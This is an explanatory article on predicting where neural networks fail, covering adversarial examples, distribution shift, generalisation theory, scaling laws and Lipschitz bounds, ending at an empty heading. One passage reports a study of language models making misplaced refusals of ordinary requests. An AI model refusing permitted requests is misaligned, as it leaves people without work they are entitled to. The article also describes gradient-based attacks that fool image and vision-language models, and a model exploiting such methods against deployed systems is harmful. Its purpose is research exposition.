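# Predicting where neural networks will fail, and making them robust

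## What does it mean to predict that a neural network will fail?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by working through examples. Neural networks sort medical scans, write text and help steer cars, and they usually do well on the examples that engineers hold back for testing. But a network that passes its tests may give a wrong answer on an input that looks almost identical to one it got right, or after someone rounds its constants to save memory. Robustness researchers study why this happens and how to reduce it. Predicting failure has the narrower aim of identifying, before anyone relies on the network, which inputs or changes will make it fail, or at least how often it will fail.

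The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Predicting failures is useful because, as *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) explains, an organisation can manage those it expects, either by placing human checks and handovers where failures will occur or by not using the system for the tasks affected.

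### A function of inputs and weights

Mathematicians write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the full set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. For an image, x is a list of pixel brightnesses, and for text it is a list of numbers standing for pieces of words. A small change to either x or θ can alter the output, even after training, when it is natural to think of θ as fixed.

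*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) builds the function up from single neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The softmax formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Language models also end with a score for every piece of text that could come next.

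Training needs a measure of error, the loss. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the usual loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list of derivatives that says, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step the other way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)),

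where L is the loss over the training examples, ∇L its gradient and η the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives by working backwards through the layers. It can also hold the weights still and compute how fast the loss rises with each pixel. An engineer follows the gradient downhill in the weights to train a network, and an attacker follows it uphill in the pixels to fool one.

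Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone with access to a neural network can record every weight and gradient. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, because the network's parts interact in nonlinear ways and real data have resisted simple description.

The theory also depends on Petersen and Zech's assumption that the training examples and all later ones are independent draws from a single data distribution. If that assumption holds, accuracy on a held-back test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on, removes that guarantee.

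### How large is a small change?

A perturbation is a change to an input or to the weights, usually limited in size. Take a toy image of four pixels with brightnesses 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a one-layer network for telling cats from dogs. Suppose that the cat score exceeds the dog score by

2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄.

For this image the difference is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. The answer is "cat", and the margin, the gap between the chosen answer's score and the runner-up's, is 0.5.

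Suppose we now darken the first and third pixels by 0.1 and brighten the other two by 0.1. Each change lowers the cat's lead, by a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.6, so the answer changes to "dog". Darkening the first pixel alone, by 0.2, lowers the lead by only 0.4, and the answer stays "cat".

Which of these perturbations is larger depends on the norm used to measure them. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.1 for the first perturbation and 0.2 for the second. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it is 0.2 for both. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest size allowed, and it means little unless the norm is specified. For example, changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8.

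The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. Moving each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1 gives sixteen possible shifts, and only one of them flips the answer. A tester who tried shifts at random would usually miss it.

Some radii have a physical justification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that common digital images discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Text has no such natural unit, so researchers count altered characters or words, or compare rewordings with the same meaning.

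### The discovery of 2013

By 2004, spammers were getting past simple learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep networks could be fooled too, although many researchers had hoped that more complicated, nonlinear models would resist such tricks. They used the name adversarial example for an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The formal definition in Petersen and Zech also requires the true answer to stay the same, so redrawing a 3 until it is an 8 does not count.

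In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into halves and trained three small networks, two on one half and one on the other. Each network misread about 2% of the separate test images. For each test image, the researchers then searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by the L2 norm, that would change the network's answer. The search succeeded every time, raising the error to 100%, with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size left the error between 2.2% and 2.6%. In another trial, 51% of the answers were still right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits.

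The same altered image could also fool more than one network. After the researchers enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, images altered to fool a network trained on one half of the data fooled the network trained on the other half 43% of the time.

The 2% test error did not reveal any of this, because a test set is a sample from the data distribution and the altered images have practically no chance of appearing in such a sample. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every test image, though they admitted they did not know how common such examples were. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village. The weakness persists in current models. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026),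 researchers fooled models that take both pictures and text by attacking only the part that encodes the picture.

### Four ways to fail

The 2013 result concerns worst-case perturbations. At least one change to the input within some radius makes the network answer wrongly. Such a change may never arise by accident, but it matters when someone has a reason to look for it, or when an error would be so serious that even a small chance of one is unacceptable.

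Data can change without an attacker. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates several kinds of change with a classifier for apes and bears. The camera may add noise or blur, the apes may belong to breeds missing from the training pictures, or the picture may show a meerkat, for which neither answer is right.

Ordinary disturbances can harm a network about as much as a deliberate attack. *Intriguing properties* found random noise nearly harmless to its digit-recognition networks, but *When Certificates Fail* (2026) found otherwise for networks that decode brain signals. It tested them with a standard attack, which climbs the gradient in repeated steps while staying inside a radius, and with plausible sensor faults such as lost channels and electrical noise. At strong settings, the faults cut accuracy about as much as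 the attack did across all nine people whose recordings were used. Resistance to random noise on one kind of data therefore does not predict resistance on another.

Changes to a network's weights can also cause failures, and deployed models rarely keep the exact weights that came out of training. Engineers round them to fit smaller hardware, or train the model further for a new job. In the toy classifier, changing the weights has an effect similar to an attack on the input. If the picture stays the same but each of the four weights is lowered by 0.3, the cat's lead falls by 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.54, and the answer flips.

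The remaining kind of failure is rare bad behaviour in ordinary use, when the inputs are typical and the weights are intact. Suppose that one request in 100,000 triggers it. A test of 1,000 requests will miss it 99 times out of 100, but it will happen about a hundred times a day in a service that handles ten million requests daily. Some of these failures are systematic. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched several leading models of late 2025 for habits that appear in the wrong context, such as refusing a request or rebutting a claim when neither is called for. Of the 75 prompts that the search produced, the share showing a misplaced refusal ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.1. These figures measure how well the search worked, and are weak evidence of how often users would encounter the problem.

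### Four kinds of prediction

A proof about stated inputs is the most definite kind of prediction. In the toy example, no L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.5 ÷ 6 (about 0.083) can flip the answer, because even the worst one would reduce the lead by less than 0.5. An engineer with such a proof can stop testing that image at that radius. The proof covers only that image and changes within that radius, and the arithmetic is far harder for networks with many layers.

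A law about average performance predicts a model's accuracy over a whole population of questions from something known in advance, such as its size or its scores on easy tests. Simon and colleagues expect the coming theory of deep learning to be mostly of this type, favouring accurate statements about the average case over guarantees about the worst. An engineer can use a good law to plan for an error rate or to decide whether the next model is worth building. But a forecast of 80% accuracy does not show which 20% of the questions the model will get wrong.

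A measured indicator is a number that tends to be higher or lower where failures occur. The best known is the top softmax probability, which engineers use as a confidence score. The system accepts confident answers and passes the rest to a person. Engineers can conclude that some answers are riskier than others, but only while the correlation lasts. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) addresses the case where the network is confident but wrong, so the system accepts the wrong answer.

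An indicator can also be computed before the system answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes "assessors", separate models that learn from past results to predict whether a system will succeed on a given question. Human judgement is a doubtful substitute, since one study it reviews found that people's guesses about where AI will succeed become less reliable as systems grow more capable. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores a system and its assessor as a pair. In its illustration, a system with 50% accuracy beats one with 66% because the less accurate system's assessor is much better at identifying which answers to trust. Scoring predictability alone would be a mistake, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

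The fourth kind is an argument from the model's design. The classifier for apes and bears has two outputs, so it must mislabel the meerkat whatever its weights are. The engineer learns that more training will not help and that the design needs a third option, perhaps "neither". The engineer cannot tell from the design how often meerkats will turn up, because that depends on the world.

### What a prediction has to survive

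To show that a method can forecast failure, researchers should state its predictions before seeing the results, and the predictions should do better than a simple baseline, such as the network's ordinary test accuracy. The method should also work on models that were not used to tune it. A proof is a partial exception because a correct proof needs no track record, but its inputs and its radius (the size of the input changes it covers) should still resemble those that occur in use.

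Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, come close to an ideal example of prediction. They combined the scores of 77 language models on standard tests into three measures, then fitted curves from those measures to performance on harder tasks. They fitted the curves on the 47 weaker models and checked them on the 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and compared them with 20 newer models that September. On four tasks that other researchers had thought unpredictable, their forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts based on training computation, the natural baseline. These results are good evidence, but only for a law about averages.

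Many methods for catching individual errors have failed to consistently beat a simple baseline, the softmax score. Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research fields on many kinds of changed data, and softmax performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax across medical image datasets. A newer indicator may still be useful for some networks. The one in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* improves on softmax most for networks whose softmax score ranks errors badly, and only slightly where that score already works well.

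Perhaps the hardest condition is that a prediction method carry over to other models. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) criticized most papers proposing a measure of how well a network will do on new data for testing it on only a few networks. They tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to averaging the results of such studies because a theory is "as strong as its weakest part". They tested whether 24 measures could predict how changing one training setting would affect the gap between training and test error. Some did well on average, but every measure was wrong every time in its worst setting.

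The problem can come from something as basic as the choice of training algorithm. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tracked the path norm, a widely used measure computed from a network's weights, while they trained the same network on the same pictures of clothing. Switching from one common algorithm to another moved the path norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1, but the test error barely changed. The difference in path norm between the two trained networks therefore mostly reflected which algorithm had trained them.

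## Can a general theory of learning foresee poor generalisation?

The path norm and many similar measures come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that uses information available during training to try to guarantee a model's performance on new data. Its central result is the generalisation bound, an upper limit on the gap between a model's error rates on its training examples and on new examples from the same distribution. When this limit is small, a low error rate in training reliably predicts a low error rate on the new examples.

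In the simplest case, training picks one function from a list of N candidates after seeing n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every function on the list is then at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

The bound has to cover every candidate function because nobody knows beforehand which one training will produce. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.023, so a model that gets 5% of its training examples wrong should get at most 7.3% of new ones wrong.

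Most lists are infinite, so theorists replace N with capacity, a measure of how flexibly the functions can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that capacity is a property of the whole list, and that counting parameters can give a badly wrong estimate of it. For example, the family of curves sin(ax) has one adjustable number, a, but its capacity is infinite by the usual measure.

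Deep networks have far too much capacity for such bounds to be useful. For a network with 1.65 million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training pictures, the formula above gives a limit of about 19, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists could still hope that training reaches only a small, simple part of the list.

### Networks that memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained several networks with the usual settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception image classifier with 1.65 million weights, learned 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored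 85.75% on the test.

The design, the number of weights and the training algorithm were the same both times, yet the gap was about 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound computed only from those three things is the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels. The result also held for larger pictures in ImageNet, a much bigger collection, where a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

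Regularisation, which covers techniques such as penalising large weights, did not explain the good test scores either. Adding two such techniques raised Inception's score on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network achieved most of its performance without them.

The experiment left open whether a bound could use properties of the particular network that training produces. Zhang and colleagues noted that in linear models gradient descent finds a solution with small weights without being constrained to do so, and many researchers have since argued that training favours simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a set of functions. They know of no theorem that connects it to the simplicity of a single function, so the newer explanations rely on an unproven link.

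### Bounds that grow while errors shrink

Theorists responded to the 2016 result with bounds that depend on the trained weights, for example on how far they have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds by training five-layer networks on increasing numbers of MNIST digits. With n training digits, test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, so doubling the data removed about a quarter of the errors. The bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, or about 60% with each doubling. Bounds that rise while test error falls are little help in deciding when to trust a network, though the problem was less severe when the networks trained on larger batches.

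Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that a single limit on the gap between training and test error hold for every function under consideration. Their proof uses a linear classifier whose inputs have a short part that reveals the class and a long part that is random noise. During training, the classifier stores the useful signal and the sum of the training examples' noise. The stored noise has little effect on a new example, whose own noise is unrelated, so the classifier answers correctly. But if someone reverses the noise in every training example, the stored noise pushes every answer towards the wrong class.

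The reversed set is just as probable a sample as the original, so a uniform bound must cover it too. The bound is therefore close to 1 even though the real test error is close to 0. This holds even if the list contains only functions that training produces and that all have tiny test errors.

A network trained in the ordinary way behaved similarly. It learned to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and its test error fell with more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere, which changes its correct label, and the network got all of them wrong. This is roughly the reverse of an adversarial example, because the correct label changes while the network's answer stays the same. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained networks are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities where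 random test points almost never fall.

Their theorem does not rule out one-sided bounds, which would limit only how far test error can exceed training error. Uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

### A mechanics of learning

A theory of learning can predict what usually happens, as physicists do for gases, instead of offering guarantees. In 2026, Simon and colleagues set out a programme of this kind, which they call learning mechanics. It aims to predict aggregate quantities, such as average test error and the broad course of training, and to check the predictions by experiment.

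Proponents of a general theory of learning draw on five bodies of work. In one, researchers study simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which omit the nonlinear functions between layers and learn the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones. In another, researchers let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, which simplifies the mathematics. Depending on how the initial weights shrink as the network grows, such a network is either "lazy", meaning its internal representations barely change in training, or "rich", meaning it learns new features.

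Work on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, has had perhaps the clearest practical benefit. Engineers can now tune the step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Researchers also look for behaviour that different systems share. For instance, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The remaining work collects empirical laws, the best known of which are scaling laws. Within a family of models, test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the computation used. If loss falls as D^−0.1, where D is the amount of data, ten times as much data cuts the loss by about 21%. These laws hold across many orders of magnitude, so developers can forecast a model's final loss before paying for the training run, as Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.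 Researchers have fitted similar laws to accuracy under attack. But no theory can yet derive the exponent from the data and the model's design in realistic settings, so developers have to measure it on smaller models.

### When more data makes a model worse

Statisticians long expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling while the model is too simple and rising once it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and co-workers described a different curve, double descent, in which test error peaks where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention that other researchers have disputed this, arguing that some of the curves, though not those for deep networks, become U-shaped under a proper measure of model size.

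A similar peak appears when the model stays the same and the data grow, and in linear regression one can calculate it. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give a formula for the average squared error, E. Suppose that a model has M weights and n training examples, and let r = n/M. The inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1, the correct output is a weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1, and the training labels contain noise with variance v. Without regularisation, the formula reduces to

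E = (1 − r) + v·r/(1 − r) when r < 1,

E = v/(r − 1) when r > 1.

The term 1 − r is the part of the target that the model has not yet had enough data to learn, and the terms with v are the damage done by noisy labels. With 1,000 weights and v = 0.1, the formula gives these errors:

| Training examples | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 |
| 680 | 0.53 |
| 900 | 1.00 |
| 990 | 9.91 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 |
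| 2,000 | 0.10 |

A model that always answered zero would score 1, so the model trained on 990 examples does far worse than that. When there are as many examples as weights, only one set of weights fits every label, including the noise, and those weights tend to be very large. With fewer examples, many sets fit and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights, while with more examples the noise averages out.

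A penalty on large weights flattens the peak, and the theory also gives the best strength for the penalty, which is proportional to the noise variance. In simulations with 120 inputs, Canatar and colleagues found that the measured errors matched the predicted curves. An engineer fitting such a model could therefore predict the peak in advance. In a deep network, however, the number of weights gives only a rough idea of where the peak will be.

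### Predicting a learning curve

Kernel regression comes closer to real networks. It answers a new question by comparing the input with every training example, using a similarity function called a kernel. A very wide network in the lazy regime does much the same thing, because its output stays close to

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the initial set of weights and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Since this expression is linear in the weights, training the network by least squares amounts to kernel regression, with a kernel that depends only on the initial gradients.

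The theory breaks the target function into patterns. Each pattern i has a size aᵢ and an eigenvalue sᵢ, which measures how readily the kernel picks the pattern up. After n examples the model has learned, on average, a fraction n·sᵢ/(n·sᵢ + κ) of the pattern, which leaves

bᵢ = aᵢ·κ/(n·sᵢ + κ)

unlearned. If the labels contain no noise, the average squared error is

E = (b₁² + b₂² + …)/(1 − γ).

Here κ is a threshold that falls as training data increase, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for chance variation in the training sample. Both follow from the eigenvalues, n and the penalty on large weights. When n·sᵢ is nine times κ, the model has learned 90% of the pattern, and 1% of the pattern's squared size remains in the sum. When n·sᵢ is a ninth of κ, 81% of the squared size remains.

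Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, earlier approximated learning curves from the eigenvalues and showed that the eigenvalues alone do not always determine the curve. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the division of the error into patterns. But finding the eigenvalues usually meant computing the kernel for every pair of examples, a large part of the work of running the regression.

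In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoided this step. They estimated the eigenvalues from the data's covariance, which records how pixels vary together, and used a sample of the labels to measure how much of each pattern the target contained. Their predicted curves closely followed the measured errors on several sets of real images. For some artificial targets on ImageNet pictures, they predicted both how many examples the model would need and how the error would shrink.

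Their approximation assumes that the data roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. It worked less well on simple data such as MNIST and tables of numbers, which fit that assumption worse than complex photographs do. They also trained three-layer networks that do learn features, and the theory predicted the order in which these networks learned different patterns. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker result than predicting the networks' test error.

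### When the test data change

Canatar and colleagues extended the kernel formula to distribution shift. They defined an overlap matrix, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average product of patterns i and j over the test data. Without label noise, the error after a shift is the sum of bᵢ·bⱼ·Oᵢⱼ over all pairs of patterns, plus a term for random variation in the training sample. A shift towards inputs where the unlearned patterns are strong raises the error, and a shift away from them lowers it, so a model can do better on shifted data than on data like its training set.

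They tried this on 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s. They used the formula to find which images to test more often to raise or lower the error, then trained networks with 2,000 neurons per layer. The measured errors agreed well with the predictions in both cases.

In the linear case, if the target depends on a feature that never varied in the training data, adding more such data does not remove the error due to that feature. In one simulation, the target depended on 60 inputs but only 40 of them varied in training, and the error levelled off above zero.

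To use the formula, an engineer has to know the test distribution in advance, which is rarely possible for a system in public use. The derivation also relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous.

### What averages leave out

Most real networks do not stay in the lazy regime. Because they learn features, they often need fewer examples than kernel theory predicts. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the linear approximation during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new task. If so, the formulas may apply better to fine-tuning than to the original training.

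Nguyen argues that researchers often cannot use existing theory to specify in advance when a network will generalise or stay reliable, and that they have no dependable test for whether an input is out-of-distribution. Many explanations are offered after the fact, and several may fit the same behaviour. This criticism partly applies to scaling laws, which researchers found by measurement and still cannot explain. It applies less to the kernel results, which turn measurements of the data into numerical predictions that an experiment could contradict.

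Even a theory that perfectly predicted average error would miss much of what matters for robustness. For example, a formula that exactly predicted the test error of the 2013 digit networks would not have shown that small, deliberate changes could make them misclassify every image.

Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that deep learning's successes are recent, experiments need few resources and major sciences also took decades. They concede that today's solvable models are primitive compared with large language models, but point out that partial theories already help engineers choose settings for large models. They also accept that a model's goals and other high-level behaviour need separate study, and that the field needs a theory of data as well as one of learning.

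These are reasonable answers to the charge that theory is useless, but they do not bring theory much closer to predicting individual failures. The programme ends with ten open problems, including how to predict scaling exponents and what makes a good training algorithm, but none is about predicting which inputs a trained network will get wrong.

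## How does a small change to the input become a large change in the output?

Derivatives describe how the output changes around a single input, which a theory of average error does not. The easiest case to work out is a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with such a linear score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If a perturbation changes each input xᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ|, so the largest possible shift is

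ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Reversing all the changes lowers the score by the same amount.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The worst perturbation shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The worst case is √3,072, or about 55, times larger. A classifier with a margin of 0.5 would withstand practically any random change of this size but not the worst perturbation.

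A deliberate change to the input affects the output more than random noise of the same size, and the ratio between the two effects grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For an ImageNet classifier that takes 150,528 numbers as input, the ratio is about 388. This helps explain why random noise hardly affected the digit networks of 2013, while deliberate changes of the same size fooled them every time.

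Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If so, one gradient should be enough for an attack. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss L changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, this is exactly the worst perturbation, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A radius of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

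*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption that networks are linear. A network that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is made up of many pieces and is exactly linear within each one. The original image and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. This contradicts the claim that networks are linear over the whole distance, but the attack can still work as long as the slope stays roughly the same from one piece to the next.

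### How layers multiply a change

The Jacobian, J, is a table of derivatives with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry says how fast that output rises as that input rises, so for a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, the cat's lead was 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄, and its Jacobian is the single row (2, −1, 1, −2). The L2 length of this row, √10 or about 3.2, is the most the lead can change per unit of L2 perturbation. A lead of 0.5 therefore stays positive under any perturbation shorter than about 0.16.

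A deep network has a different Jacobian at each input. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number C for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ C‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, use an equivalent definition, the largest norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere, where the norm is the greatest factor by which J stretches any vector. A large constant does not mean that a particular picture is easy to misclassify, since the steep region may be far away or the picture's margin may be wide. A wide margin is no reassurance by itself either. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than one built to have a small constant, yet lose it over a much shorter distance.

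By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a network is the product of its layers' Jacobians. If each layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most 1.5, two layers can stretch it by at most 2.25, and ten by at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A perturbation of length 0.1 could then, in principle, change the output by about 5.8. Szegedy and colleagues found large products of this kind in 2013 and offered them as an early explanation of adversarial examples. But the product is only an upper limit, and it can be large even when the network is stable.

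Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound on how much a network can amplify a change. One reason this bound can be loose is that a layer applies its largest stretch in only one direction, and *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) notes that these directions usually don't line up from layer to layer. If one layer multiplies horizontal changes by 1.5 and vertical ones by 0.5, and the next does the reverse, the bound for the pair is 2.25, but together they multiply every change by 0.75. Five such pairs have a bound of about 58, yet they shrink every change to about a quarter of its size.

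The nonlinear functions between layers reduce the stretch further. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero blocks small changes completely. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound does not account for the slopes of common activation functions, which lie between 0 and 1.

Khromov and Singh measured how loose the bound is. They trained a small network to separate three groups of points in a plane. The product of its layers' constants was 389, while the steepest slope among a million points spread over the plane was 144. The steepest slope at a training point was 136. This is close to the true maximum because some training points lie near the boundaries between classes, where the function changes fastest. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product exceeded the steepest slope they measured on ImageNet pictures by about 40 orders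 of magnitude.

Sampling can miss the steepest point, so measured slopes give only a lower limit on the maximum slope. Khromov and Singh checked this limit on a smaller ResNet by blending the pictures with the steepest slopes to make a million new inputs. The slopes at these inputs were less than twice as steep as before, which suggests that the lower limit is much closer to the true maximum than the product is.

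Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays practical for all large networks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) instead compute an upper limit that holds only in a region around one input. As the region shrinks, this limit approaches the norm of the Jacobian at that input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that sampling often gives close estimates but no guarantees, while multiplying the constants of the individual layers is quick and gives a guaranteed but loose upper limit. Engineers can also avoid the estimation problem by building networks to have a small constant.

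### Networks that have learned nothing

Theorists have studied networks with random weights to find out whether adversarial examples can arise without training.

If a linear classifier has d inputs and random weights w, its score for a given input x is typically only about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d, because a random direction in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to x. Moving x directly against w by a distance of about ‖x‖/√d brings the score to zero. For a picture with 3,072 brightness values, that distance is 1.8% of ‖x‖. If the values are around 0.5 and the change is spread evenly, each value moves by about 0.009, or a little over 2/255.

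*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extended this to deep, fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any given input, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, almost certainly reverses the sign of the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step is enough in two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covered deeper networks without restricting their width.

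Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples too. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations in high dimensions: if a set contains a substantial share of all rotations, almost every rotation is close to one in the set. Daniely considers all the inputs that rotations can produce from the original one. A random network typically gives each of its two answers to a substantial share of these inputs, so almost every one is close to another that gets the opposite answer. The random weights favour no direction, so the same very probably holds for the original input. The proof does not show how to find the nearby input, and the distance it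 guarantees is not always the shortest possible.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) closed both gaps. They proved that a single gradient step of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d reverses the network's answer with probability at least 95%. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a random linear classifier requires a change of that order.

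The core of their proof needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The size of the score at x is at most some constant a, the slope there is at least some constant C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that region. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive score by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

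which is more than a, so the sign flips. The network does not have to be linear over this distance, only to have a slope that stays fairly steady.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The number of channels (values stored at each position) must also exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour picture has three channels, so it may not meet this condition. Since the result is stated as an order of magnitude, it does not give a radius for any particular network.

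These theorems show that networks with random weights are already fragile, so fragility needs neither bad data nor a fault in training, and training or the design has to remove it. They do not show that trained networks are fragile, because training changes the weights and could make the slopes around real pictures flatter or steeper. A random network's answers are also meaningless, so reversing one is not an error in the usual sense. Daniely cites proofs for trained networks, but only for those with two layers.

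### Rewording a question

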